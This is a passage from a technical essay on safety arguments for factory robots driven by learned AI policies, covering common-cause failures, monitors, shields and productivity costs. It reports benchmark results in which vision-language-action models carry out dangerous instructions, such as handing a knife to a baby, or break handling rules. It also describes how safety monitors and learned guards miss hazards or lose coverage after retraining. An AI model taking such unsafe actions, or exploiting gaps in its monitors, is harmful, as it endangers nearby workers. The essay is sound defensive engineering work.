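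**Adding a safety function** is the natural choice when a simple sensor can detect the danger. An interlock can prevent the older machine from starting while a technician has its door open, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes start and restart interlocks in its scope. The previous section's rule that the gripper may open only over a machine tool isn't enough for the steel bar, because the clamp may still be open. A safety-rated switch on the clamp can keep the gripper shut until the clamp has closed.

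Each new function can also fail, and its failures add to the total. Two more PL d functions would raise the upper limit for 10,000 robots from 40 dangerous failures a year to 120. This added risk is small compared with the risk of leaving the hazards uncovered. The bigger difficulty is that no simple sensor can detect whether a stack of irregular workpieces is stable.

**Keeping people away** protects them better from a falling stack. A fence around the storage rack still protects people after the robot has left, which the scanner can't do. Stopping the robot doesn't make the stack safer, so the gate has to stay locked until someone has made sure that the stack is stable. That person needs a way to check the stack from outside the fence or to secure it before walking underneath.

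The designer can handle the knife the same way, by giving up on contact and having the scanner stop the arm whenever someone approaches. In the shared aisle, the robot could carry workpieces in a closed compartment, with the arm folded and locked by a mechanism the policy doesn't control. The arm would then move only inside fenced loading areas.

**Abandoning the no-credit claim** means arguing that the policy will rarely pick up a knife or build an unstable stack. The designer can do this for one hazard and keep the no-credit argument for collisions, as long as the safety case states which hazard depends on the policy and includes evidence that the policy can be relied on there. Leaving the hazard off the list also abandons the claim, but without anybody noticing, and the safety case then relies on the policy's good behaviour without evidence.

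### How often robot models take unsafe actions

Of several experiments from 2026, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) comes closest to testing which dangers geometric limits miss. It pairs tasks that need the same motion but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. A speed, position or force limit can't distinguish the two.

They trained the models only on the safe versions. They then tested π₀, a vision-language-action model, on a real Franka arm with five families of tasks and 100 trials per condition, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for the baby. They repeated the test after "refusal training", which mixed in an equal number of demonstrations of the robot backing away from a dangerous task.

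| Task family | Safe version completed | Dangerous version completed | Dangerous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Before refusal training, the model attempted the dangerous task almost as often as the safe one. Its failures were often due to clumsy execution. In simulation, π₀ completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before the harm in 61%.

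Refusal training helped a great deal and did not reduce success on the safe tasks. In simulation, the trained model still completed 4% of the dangerous tasks, mostly in pairs that look and sound alike, including the baby and the knife. Even the 0.4% it completed on the real arm is high by the standards of safety functions. If the example robot received one dangerous instruction every working day, it would carry out about one a year, whereas a PL d stop fails dangerously at most once in 250 years. This comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues told the model to do the dangerous thing, so their results measure how often it obeys dangerous instructions, not how often it would create a hazard unprompted.

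*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined hazards that arise while a robot follows harmless instructions. It tested 24 policies in two simulated environments, with 800 runs per policy on a tabletop and 900 in a kitchen. A run counted as unsafe if it broke any rule that applied to the task, for example by exceeding 200 N of contact force, shifting a nearby object by more than 5 mm or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees.

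Fifteen of the tabletop policies completed over 90% of their tasks, yet between 18% and 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke a rule, depending on the policy. Kitchen policies that succeeded more often weren't safer. The one with the highest success rate, 81.9%, was unsafe in half its runs.

The breakdown by rule is more useful for the present question, because a force limit might catch the first kind of violation but would miss the other two:

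| Rule broken | Tabletop runs | Kitchen runs |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Nearby object shifted more than 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Carried object tilted more than 15 degrees | 13.4% | 46.9% |

The percentages cover only the runs to which each rule applied. In one set of tabletop tasks, the model π₀.₅ shifted a nearby object in 23.5% of runs but exceeded the force limit in only 1%, so a force limit would have missed nearly all of its violations. In the kitchen, the tilting typically lasted almost three seconds, long enough to empty a cup.

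Even the force violations might end before a protective stop can act. On the tabletop, the force typically stayed above 200 N for a single control step of 0.05 seconds, while the example robot needs 0.1 seconds to react. These durations are uncertain because the simulator models contact crudely. A motor that physically can't push that hard would be better protection.

Many of the violations were minor. When Fan and colleagues relaxed the limits to 500 N, 50 mm and 30 degrees and doubled the joint torque limit, the share of unsafe runs fell from 22% to 5% on the tabletop and from 51% to 18% in the kitchen. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, which suggests the task may require breaking one. The scenes contained no people, so the results measure rough handling, not injuries. Still, if one run in 20 in a factory involved such rough handling, that would be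 a hazard worth listing.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed *RoboShackles* to test how models respond when people could be hurt. They edited real images of robots to add dangers such as a knife near a hand, a live appliance in a sink or an object at the edge of a shelf, then tested 13 models on 1,200 of these scenes without moving a robot. A response counted as safe only if the model commanded practically no motion. One model, WoG, commanded motion in 98.92% of the scenes before training on similar scenes and in 9.67% afterwards.

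This experiment is weaker evidence than the other two. The test counts any motion as unsafe, even moving the knife away from the hand. The improvement may also be partly an artefact, since all the dangerous training scenes were edited images and all the safe ones were ordinary recordings. WoG could have learned to stop when an image looks edited.

None of these experiments gives an hourly rate that a designer could use in place of a PFH. But they show that such actions happen often enough to mention, at least in models without special safety training.

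### Guards that need AI to see

Adding a camera and a second learned model that stops the robot when it detects a blade would protect against the knife only with a guard that itself depends on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *unassuredly guarded* when its guard depends on AI, typically for perception. In an *assuredly guarded* system, the guards that enforce the safety requirements use no AI to perceive the world or choose an action, and engineers can assure them by conventional methods. The scanner and stop circuit are guards of this kind.

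Perception usually limits what the safety functions can detect. Conventional software can easily check whether a planned motion would hit a person if it has the person's position. But if it relies on a learned model for that position and the model fails to detect the person, the check passes and the robot moves.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difficulty with the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The system then repeatedly changed its classification, switching between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". Because of these changes, it never correctly predicted her path. The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but a guard that relied on the same interpretation would have had no better information about where she was heading.

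The scanner treats every object as a person. The same shortcut would not work for knives, because a guard that treated every object in the gripper as a knife would never let the robot carry anything past anyone.

With a learned guard, engineers must also estimate how often a learned model makes a dangerous mistake, which the no-credit argument was meant to avoid. They can estimate how often the stop fails from data on its parts, but nobody has such data for a neural network that looks for knives, and it is as hard to show that this network rarely fails as it is for the policy. If the designer gives the guard no credit either, the argument has to assume that it misses every knife, which leaves the hazard uncovered. A third model to watch the second would have the same problem. The guard may also use the same cameras as the policy, so a smear of oil on a lens could blind both.

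Chen and colleagues tested a guard of this type by having Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model, check the scene and the instruction and block anything dangerous. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93% of the hazards to people, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet. Its average across seven categories was 77%. A guard that misses 23% of hazards reduces the risk by a factor of about four, less than half the factor of ten that the process industry allows for an ordinary control system. The model also blocked 33% of the safe tasks in the fire category and 22% of those in the category of hazards to people.

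There is still a good case for learned guards. Bloomfield and Rushby's main reason is that assured guards tend to be crude. In their example, a self-driving car classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. A learned guard with its own view of the road could have detected the object earlier and changed lanes, so that the emergency system would not have had to act.

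That reason doesn't apply to the knife, where no assured guard backs up the learned one. The learned guard would still probably prevent some injuries. A designer who has fenced off the loading area could sensibly add one in case somebody climbs the fence, provided that it can only slow or stop the robot and can't switch off or relax any safety function. The safety argument would not rely on the guard, just as it doesn't rely on the policy. The danger is that people at the factory come to trust the guard and take down the fence.

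Sometimes the designer can change the job so that an assured guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, so that it no longer needs to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. The equivalent for the example robot is a gripper that fits only the handles of standard closed bins, with a safety-rated switch that confirms the lid is shut before the robot drives off. The robot then couldn't pick up a knife from the bench, but it could still push one around, so the designer would still have to keep the bench clear. The robot also couldn't pick up most other things, and factories often want a learned policy because it can handle unfamiliar objects.

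## What if one cause affects both the policy and the safety functions?

If the designer assumes that the policy has permanently failed, it doesn't matter whether its failures coincide with the safety function's. A power dip or a dirty lens can't make the policy worse than the designer already assumes. The designer still has to show that, in the situations a failed policy can create, the safety function fails as rarely as its certified figure suggests.

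That figure, the PFH, covers only random failures, and Hauke and colleagues warn that nobody can infer the frequency of accidents from it. A protective stop could meet PL d by a wide margin and still fail to detect a worker behind a stack of workpieces, even with all its parts working.

### Parts that the policy and the stop share

Suppose the policy and the protective stop use the same laser scanner. If the scanner breaks, both lose their view of the aisle, but this counts only once in the no-credit argument, as a failure of the stop. Sharing the scanner does more harm when it lets the policy's computer affect the stop. If that computer can change the scanner's zones, restart it or overload its data connection, those actions are among the commands the policy's interface allows, and the designer has to assume that the policy will take the worst of them.

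Sensor data processing can be a weak point even when the rest of a system has backups. Littlewood and Rushby cite an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, on October 7, 2008. A poor algorithm for removing spikes from data on the wings' angle to the oncoming air caused the accident, and the aircraft had no differently designed backup for that software.

A complete loss of power is usually harmless for the example robot if its contactors open and its brakes close without power. A partial loss may be worse. If the policy accelerates the wheels and the arm together, the battery voltage could drop until the safety controller no longer works reliably. The designer can give the controller its own supply, or add a circuit that stops the robot when the voltage gets too low.

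If the policy and the safety logic run on the same computer, the policy could use up the memory or processor time that the logic needs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a partial separation, with a neural-network controller in one virtual machine and the safety monitor in another. When a push disturbed the system, the monitor switched to a safe controller until the system recovered, then the network took over again. This tested the switching more than the separation. Virtual machines on one computer still share its processor, power supply and the software that keeps them apart.

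A shared network is less of a problem than it sounds, because safety protocols are designed for untrusted networks. According to Hauke and colleagues, they are built to handle messages that are lost, repeated, delayed, corrupted, reordered or mixed up with ordinary traffic. They detect these faults with sequence numbers, time stamps and deadlines. If the policy floods the network, safety messages arrive late and the robot stops. Undetected errors may account for at most 1% of the permitted PFH, or 10⁻⁸ per hour for PL d.

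Sharing brakes between the policy and the protective stop is harder to avoid. A policy that brakes hard all day can overheat the shared brakes. The designer must either have the policy slow the robot with its motors and keep the brakes for the protective stop, or measure the stopping distance with the brakes as hot as the policy can make them.

### Dust, glare and electrical noise

Dust, glare and electrical noise can affect the policy's cameras and the scanner at the same time. In the no-credit argument, only the effect on the scanner matters. The scanner may mistake dust for an obstacle and stop the robot unnecessarily, or glare may blind it and cause it to miss a person.

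Even if the policy can't produce the common cause, it can drive the robot to where that cause affects the safety functions. Suppose low sun shines through a loading door for 20 minutes a day and dazzles the scanner in one-twentieth of the aisle. The designer's risk estimate can take into account that the glare lasts only 20 minutes a day, because the policy can't prolong it. But the designer shouldn't divide the estimate by a further 20 on the grounds that the robot is usually elsewhere in the aisle, because a permanently failed policy might keep the robot in the glare until someone walks past. The same goes for a dusty corner or a spot next to a welding machine that causes electrical interference.

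### The same wrong assumption in both designs

Two teams can build the policy and the stop with separate equipment and still make the same mistake. Suppose the specification for the example robot states that it drives forwards. The team that trains the policy therefore collects no examples of reversing, and the team that designs the stop puts a scanner only at the front. If the policy one day backs the robot into an aisle, the scanner can't detect anything behind the robot, even though it is working correctly.

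Treating the policy as permanently failed should expose this mistake, because the wheels can turn backwards and the worst-case command must therefore include reversing. But it won't expose mistakes about the surroundings. If both teams assume that people in the aisle are standing, the scanner may sit too high to detect someone lying on the floor, and analysing commands won't reveal the problem.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that critical software generally does what its detailed requirements specify, and that the faults are often in the requirements. They therefore want monitors to check properties taken directly from the safety case. The robot's monitor would check that nobody is within stopping distance on any side while the robot moves. A test that the front scanner responds to objects in its zone would pass even though the robot had no protection at the back.

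### A load that hides a person

The robot can also disable its own protection by accident. The example robot's scanner would normally detect a steel plate held in front of it and stop the robot. But suppose the designer has set the scanner to ignore anything closer than 20 cm, because some loads hang low at the front. A plate within that distance then blocks the scanner's view without triggering a stop.

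Say that the stop fails on one in 1,000 ordinary demands. In 1% of the situations that the policy creates, a load hides the person, and the stop fails half the time. The overall probability of failure is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00099 + 0.005 ≈ 0.006

or about six in 1,000. Five of the six come from the hidden cases. Making the stop's parts ten times more reliable would lower the total only to 5.1 in 1,000, since better parts can't see through steel.

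| Share of situations in which a load hides the person | Failures per 1,000 demands | Share of failures that come from hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 1% | 6 | 83% |
| 10% | 51 | 98% |
| 100% | 500 | 100% |

If a load hid the person in only one situation out of 500, the probability of failure would double. If a person came within reach every 15 minutes, or 16,000 times a year, and was hidden in 1% of those cases, a 50% chance of failure in the hidden cases would mean 80 missed people per robot per year. The PFH limit for PL d allows 0.004 dangerous failures in the same period.

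The figure of 1% also needs a justification that doesn't depend on the policy. If it comes from observing the present policy, the calculation relies on the policy to keep its loads out of the way in the other 99%. A permanently failed policy would hide the person whenever physically possible, which is the bottom row of the table. To use a higher row, the designer needs a physical limit on the share, such as a mechanical stop that prevents the arm from holding anything in front of the scanner.

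### What common-cause scoring covers

Machinery standards do deal with common causes, but only inside a safety function. They use the beta factor, the β in the earlier two-channel formula, for the share of failures that hit both channels. Hauke and colleagues say that it is virtually impossible to calculate precisely, so IEC 61508 has a long checklist that produces a value between 0.5% and 10%. ISO 13849-1 shortens it to eight measures:

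| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles in the two channels | 20 |
| Physical separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overpressure, overheating and similar overloads | 15 |
| Protection against temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |
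| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible failures during design | 5 |
| Training in common-cause failures | 5 |

Each measure is given all its points or none. A function with two channels, or with one channel and separate test equipment, needs at least 65 points, and the standard then treats β as 2%. Hauke and colleagues, who describe the 2015 edition, call the method a compromise with an empirical justification but not a scientific one. The contents list of the 2023 edition (ISO, 2023) still ties common-cause failure to the function's architecture.

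β can matter more than having a second channel. The earlier two-channel example had a PFH of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ with β at 2%. With β at 10%, the same formula gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is slightly worse than the 5 × 10⁻⁸ of a single channel whose tests detect 90% of its failures in time.

A designer can reach the passing score of 65 without claiming either of the two measures against environmental influences, because the other six are worth exactly 65 points. A passing score therefore doesn't show how well the scanner will withstand the dust or vibration in a particular factory, though product standards already require some immunity to such influences.

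The scoring does not include the policy. IEC defines a common-cause failure as one in which separate channels of the same subsystem fail together, and the policy isn't a channel of the stop. The specification treats the machine's ordinary control system as independent of the safety system, while acknowledging that the two may interact. The designer therefore assumes independence without a points table to test whether it holds.

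A safety scanner may have an excellent score and two processing channels that compare their results, but both channels depend on the same window. When the steel plate covers it, both indicate that nobody is there, so their results match. The share of failures that affect both channels is then effectively 100%, whatever β the designer has calculated from the components.

### How retraining can make a monitor less effective

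Engineers sometimes test a monitor with one version of a policy, measure the share of dangerous situations it resolves, and apply that share to later versions. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this is safe. They used a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that could brake. The monitor had its own laser sensor and used no machine learning.

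They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, recording every crash. Then they replayed each run with the monitor's emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of crashes that it prevented. The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, and each cell gives the earlier value first:

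| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version drove better than the second in all four conditions, but it crashed more often than the second when each was combined with the monitor. With twice the vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. Through training, the network had learned to handle many of the situations that the monitor could also handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for both. An engineer who still used the coverage measured with the second version would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

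The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so the numbers can't predict how a real vehicle would behave. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as proof that the effect can occur. Training didn't always make things worse. With the monitor, the first version crashed more often than the fifth, and the monitor reduced crashes with every version. But one clear example is enough to refute an argument that assumes coverage stays the same.

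The same thing could happen to a robot in the hidden-person example. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes a year, ten of them while the person is hidden, and the stop fails about six times. Retraining then cuts the mistakes to 100, but ten still happen while the person is hidden. The stop now fails about five times, so making a tenth as many mistakes has reduced accidents by only 15%. If 20 of the 100 remaining mistakes had happened while the person was hidden, perhaps because the new policy carries bigger loads, accidents would have risen to ten.

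Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. Treating the policy as permanently failed avoids this work only if the designer has calculated the stop's chance of failure for the worst situations the robot can create. A failure rate measured in tests with a real policy depends on that policy, so a safety case that uses this rate relies on the policy's behaviour even if it never mentions that behaviour.

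### The Airbus A340 fuel incident

On February 8, 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power over the Netherlands, about 11 hours after takeoff. A few minutes later a second engine began to fail. The aircraft still had plenty of fuel, but not in the tanks feeding those two engines. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes how the crew opened the valves connecting the fuel tanks to all the engines, which saved the second engine, and landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

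Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, one in charge and the other in reserve. The one in charge lost its outputs, so it could not operate the valves and pumps or send warnings. The reserve computer did not take over, possibly because the system rated the reserve's condition as worse. According to *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, the crew should have had a first warning almost eight hours before the engine stopped.

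A separate unit also measured the fuel and produced its own low-level signal. This backup probably worked, and its signal would have come more than 20 minutes before the tank ran dry at the rate the engine was using fuel. But the computer that displayed warnings ignored the backup signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and it classified at least one as still working. The warning therefore depended on a correct diagnosis of the system it was meant to monitor.

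The designers may have had a sensible reason. Littlewood and Rushby suggest they wanted to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had more sensor data and could judge the fuel level more accurately. They trace the fault to a mistaken idea of how to assess the computers' health. This mistake affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer, so separate hardware could not have corrected it.

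The investigators recommended that the backup signal always trigger a warning, whatever the condition of the other fuel systems. European rules for helicopters already required a low-fuel warning independent of the normal fuel gauge, but the rules for large aeroplanes didn't specifically require a low-fuel warning. The *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* from the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, reproduces a further recommendation that the US authorities check that low-fuel warnings on large aircraft are independent of both fuel control and fuel measurement.

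A robot designer can easily build in the same dependence. The example robot has to get very close to a machine tool to load it, and the scanner would treat the machine as an obstacle. Suppose the safety controller therefore ignores the front of the zone whenever the navigation software reports that the robot is docking. If that report is wrong, the scanner may detect a worker and the controller will disregard the signal. If the policy can influence the report, a designer who treats the policy as permanently failed must assume that the report will be wrong at the worst moment. A safety-rated switch that only the machine tool's dock can operate would remove the dependence.

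### Separate sensors, separate hardware and fault injection

Giving the stop its own sensor prevents the policy's computer from changing or overloading it, but the sensor may still fail to detect the person. The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested had its own sensor, and its coverage still fell.

Where a load can block the view, a second scanner in another position is more useful than a better one in the same place. If the second scanner detects the person in nine out of ten of the hidden cases, the share of hidden cases falls from 1% to 0.1% and the stop's failures fall from 6 to 1.5 per 1,000 demands. The designer must check that one load can't cover both scanners, and the new figure still depends on the accuracy of the original 1%.

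Using different technologies in the two channels can help protect against design faults. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight-control systems with diverse software have had a great deal of service with apparently no critical failure. But experiments show that programs written independently don't fail independently. Buying from two manufacturers may provide even less diversity. The ISO 13849-1 checklist gives this as an example of diversity, but Hauke and colleagues warn that two brands may contain the same software or even the same hardware.

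For computers, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend partitioning, which means dividing a system so that a fault in one part can't spread to the critical parts. They consider partitioning mechanisms among the hardest engineering problems in computer science and advise against "homespun" solutions. On the example robot, the simplest partition is a separate safety controller whose settings the policy's computer can't change.

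Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see how the system responds. The no-credit assumption makes these tests easier to design because the engineer doesn't need the real policy. A short program can replace it and command full acceleration, flood the network or hold the largest possible plate in front of the scanner, while a dummy crosses the robot's path. The engineer can repeat the test with a low battery, hot brakes and sunlight shining into the scanner's window.

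The A340 investigation provides some evidence for the method. On a test bench, the investigators simulated the backup's low-fuel signal while both fuel computers appeared to be working, and no warning came on. When they disconnected both computers, the warning came on. A similar test could have revealed the problem before the aircraft entered service, if someone had thought to combine low fuel with a computer that only appeared to be working.

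The original failure was much harder to reproduce. Both fuel computers passed their bench tests. Airbus then flew them, along with the warning computers and backup units, in a development aircraft for 38 flights and about 95 hours. One fuel computer failed on one flight, but the other correctly took over. The investigators never established why the outputs had failed on the flight from Hong Kong.

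## What does the assumption cost in productivity?

Treating a learned policy as permanently failed makes a robot run slower or stop more often, because the designer has to keep people further away than the policy's usual behaviour would require. The robot may lose a few percent of its output where people only walk past, but a simple fixed zone can keep an arm stopped nearly all the time if it shares a workbench with people. Much of this loss comes from crude sensing and slow stops, and most of it would also occur with a robot running an ordinary script.

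### Costs of the assumption and costs of the policy

The assumption imposes some burdens before the robot does any work. The designer needs larger safety zones or lower speed limits, and perhaps fences that take up floor space. The safety equipment may have to meet a higher performance level than it would if the safety argument could rely on the policy. Some tasks are ruled out, such as handling blades beside people when the safeguard is a force limit. Improving the policy doesn't reduce any of these burdens.

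The number of stops, however, depends on how the real policy behaves. With the same zone and safety argument, a policy that waits for a worker to pass triggers fewer stops than one that cuts in front of people. Production planners should therefore base their output forecasts on the policy's measured behaviour, because assuming a permanently failed policy would mean forecasting no output.

Safety designers and production planners can reasonably use different assumptions about the policy, because a planner who overestimates it causes the factory to miss a production target, while a safety designer who does so could get someone hurt.

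Planners can even use another learned model for their estimates, since nobody's safety depends on its predictions. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety-related downtime as a major source of random variation in cycle times, and trains networks on process data to predict how much a robot will slow down.

### The example robot in a busy aisle

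Suppose people walk past the example robot 30 times an hour at a distance of 1.5 metres, and each protective stop takes 8 seconds, including the restart. With a speed limit of 2.0 m/s, the robot needs 1.86 metres of separation, as calculated earlier, so every passer-by triggers a stop. The robot loses 240 seconds an hour, or 6.7% of its time. In a 4,000-hour year, it loses 267 hours.

With a limit of 1.0 m/s, the distance falls to 1.09 metres and the passers-by no longer trigger stops, but every motion that used to run at 2.0 m/s takes twice as long. If the robot spends more than about 7% of its working time at full speed, halving the speed loses more time than the stops did.

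A limit in between may be better than either. With the faster robot's brakes, a limit of 1.4 m/s requires 1.31 metres, or 1.47 metres if the policy can accelerate at 2 m/s² during the reaction time. People can pass at 1.5 metres in both cases. The table gives the output as a percentage of what the robot would produce at 2.0 m/s without any stops, ignoring the time it spends accelerating:

| Speed limit | Required distance | Stops per hour | Output if 10% of the work is at full speed | Output if 25% of the work is at full speed |
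|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 1.86 m | 30 | 93% | 93% |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.31 m | 0 | 96% | 90% |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.09 m | 0 | 91% | 80% |

A robot that spends most of its time loading machines should use the middle setting, while one that drives more should accept the stops. The lowest limit is worthwhile only if people often pass closer than the middle setting allows. Real workers don't always pass at exactly 1.5 metres, so a few would probably still stop the robot at 1.4 m/s.

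Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write this trade-off as a cost to minimise:

lost time = c_s × λ + c_p × (1 − v / v_nom)

Here λ is how often the zone makes the robot stop, c_s is the time lost per stop, v is the highest speed the zone permits, v_nom is the robot's normal speed, and c_p is the penalty for running below v_nom. Enlarging the zone increases the first term and reduces the second.

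The quality of the policy affects λ. If the policy keeps the robot more than 1.86 metres from people on 20 of the 30 passes, the robot stops ten times an hour and loses 2.2% of its time instead of 6.7%. The planner can count on this improvement while it lasts, but the safety designer still has to keep the 1.86-metre zone.

### Experiments with verified shields

A shield is software that checks each motion before the robot makes it and replaces unsafe motions with safe ones. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, added one to a simulated six-joint arm whose controller learned by trial and error. The controller chose a new target five times a second. The shield ran 250 times a second. Each time, it calculated a short piece of the intended motion followed by a complete stop, then calculated everywhere the person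 could reach before the arm stopped, moving at up to 2 m/s. If the space the arm would move through overlapped the space the person could reach, the arm carried out the last stop that the shield had verified.

The shield uses no information about how good the controller is, so it fits a safety argument that does not rely on the controller. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random targets while a person, animated from motion-capture data, walked up to the table and worked there. The arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it.

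The arm reached its target in about 65% of episodes with or without the shield. Another 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way. In the second experiment, the person always stood in the direct path. The shielded controller learned to go around the person, while the unshielded one never learned to reach the target and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training.

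These results suggest that a shield doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks a robot completes, and that it can help during training by preventing collisions from cutting episodes short. They don't show how much the shield slows the robot, because an episode counts as a success even if the arm arrives late.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, measured the slowdown directly. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, within reach of a stationary arm. Each task lasted three minutes, which gave 30 recordings. They then simulated the arm moving between two points on the same table under different safety methods and measured how much of its unrestricted motion it completed:

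| Safety method | Share of unrestricted motion |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Limit the contact energy, treating every contact as a possible clamp | 82.3% |
| Limit the contact energy, with stricter limits only where clamping is possible | 92.6% |

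The last method, their SARA shield, allows the arm to touch a person if the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit for the part of the body it touches. It also checks whether the arm could trap the person against the table or between two of its own parts, since a person who can move away tolerates a much harder knock from a sharp tool. On a real arm, the SARA shield completed 93.7% of the unrestricted motion, compared with 55.9% for the method that stops at the last moment.

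The 6.8% result is so low because people worked at the robot's table and were nearly always inside the fixed zone. It doesn't apply to an aisle where people only pass by. The SARA shield result also depends on a motion-capture system that tracks the person's whole body. In a safety argument, the tracking and the software would have to be reliable enough to form part of a safety function.

In simulations that Bajrami and colleagues cite, a controller that continuously recalculated the zones around an arm also cut total task time, by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones.

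### Evidence from production lines

The effects measured in working factories are smaller. Bajrami and colleagues installed cameras in two production cells to record where people walked over several shifts. They used those paths to count the stops that each permitted zone would have caused. For one cell, they proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average.

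This method uses people's normal behaviour to propose zones, but the safety argument doesn't rely on that behaviour. Every proposed zone still has to satisfy the separation formula for someone walking at 1.6 m/s, and a safety engineer reviews it before anyone changes the cell. If the camera miscounts people, the zone may be less productive, but it won't be less safe. The sample was only two cells, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private, so it is hard to tell how much of the 9% came from the new zones.

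*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of learned controllers on a live electric-motor line at Neuromeka, the robot maker that employs the researchers. An unfenced two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables. A neural network used laser measurements of the surroundings to slow the robot to 70% of normal speed when something came near and to stop it when something entered its workspace.

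To estimate the cost in time, Kim and colleagues recorded the production of ten motors with workers present and replayed the data with different safety methods. Compared with a robot that never slowed down, production time rose by:

- 9% with the learned monitor;
- 11% with stop zones that grew and shrank with the speed of each part of the robot;
- 23% with an immediate stop whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table.

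The full run is consistent with the first figure. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds, 8% longer than its normal cycle of 159 seconds. That 8% also includes some waiting while workers handled materials.

A no-credit argument can't rely on the learned monitor, which Kim and colleagues describe as a research prototype rather than a certified safety system. Their analysis of contact energy assumes a blunt impact, but one of the arms carries a soldering iron. Without credit for the controller, the designer would have to keep people out of reach of the iron instead of just slowing the robot, so the productivity loss would probably be closer to 23% than to 9%.

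Even a 23% increase in the robot's cycle time, to about 196 seconds, might be acceptable. Before automation, one operator spent 319 seconds per motor on three jobs in sequence, and soldering took about half of that. While the robot solders, the operator can do the other two jobs, so this stage of the line would still produce about 63% more motors than before.

Both studies involved robots that stay in one place. A wheeled robot meets more people, and a humanoid needs more room because it takes longer to stop. In the Siemens humanoid cell described earlier, a person could walk up to 2.0 metres before the robot stopped, which is more than the cell's shorter side of 1.5 metres. Keeping people that far away takes up floor space even when nobody triggers a stop.

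### How much of the cost comes from giving no credit?

A scripted robot in the same aisle would also lose 6.7% of its time. Even if its program never commands more than 1.0 m/s, the designer can't use that limit to shrink the zone unless a safety function enforces it. In a survey of German system integrators that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. Kim and colleagues note that most industrial manipulation still relies on fixed scripts, so this complaint is not specific to learned policies.

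Giving the policy full credit in this example could recover at most the 6.7%. If the designer trusted it to slow to 0.5 m/s near people, the zone could shrink to well under 1.5 metres and the robot could drive at full speed elsewhere. But the designer can recover most of that time without trusting the policy, as the last part of this section explains.

The assumption reduces productivity more when a learned policy's movements or the objects it handles are unpredictable. If a robot follows a script, the designer can set tight position limits around its known path. Thumm and colleagues point out that many formal safety methods assume such a path, which an autonomous robot doesn't have. Equally tight limits could prevent a learned policy from doing the varied work the factory bought it for.

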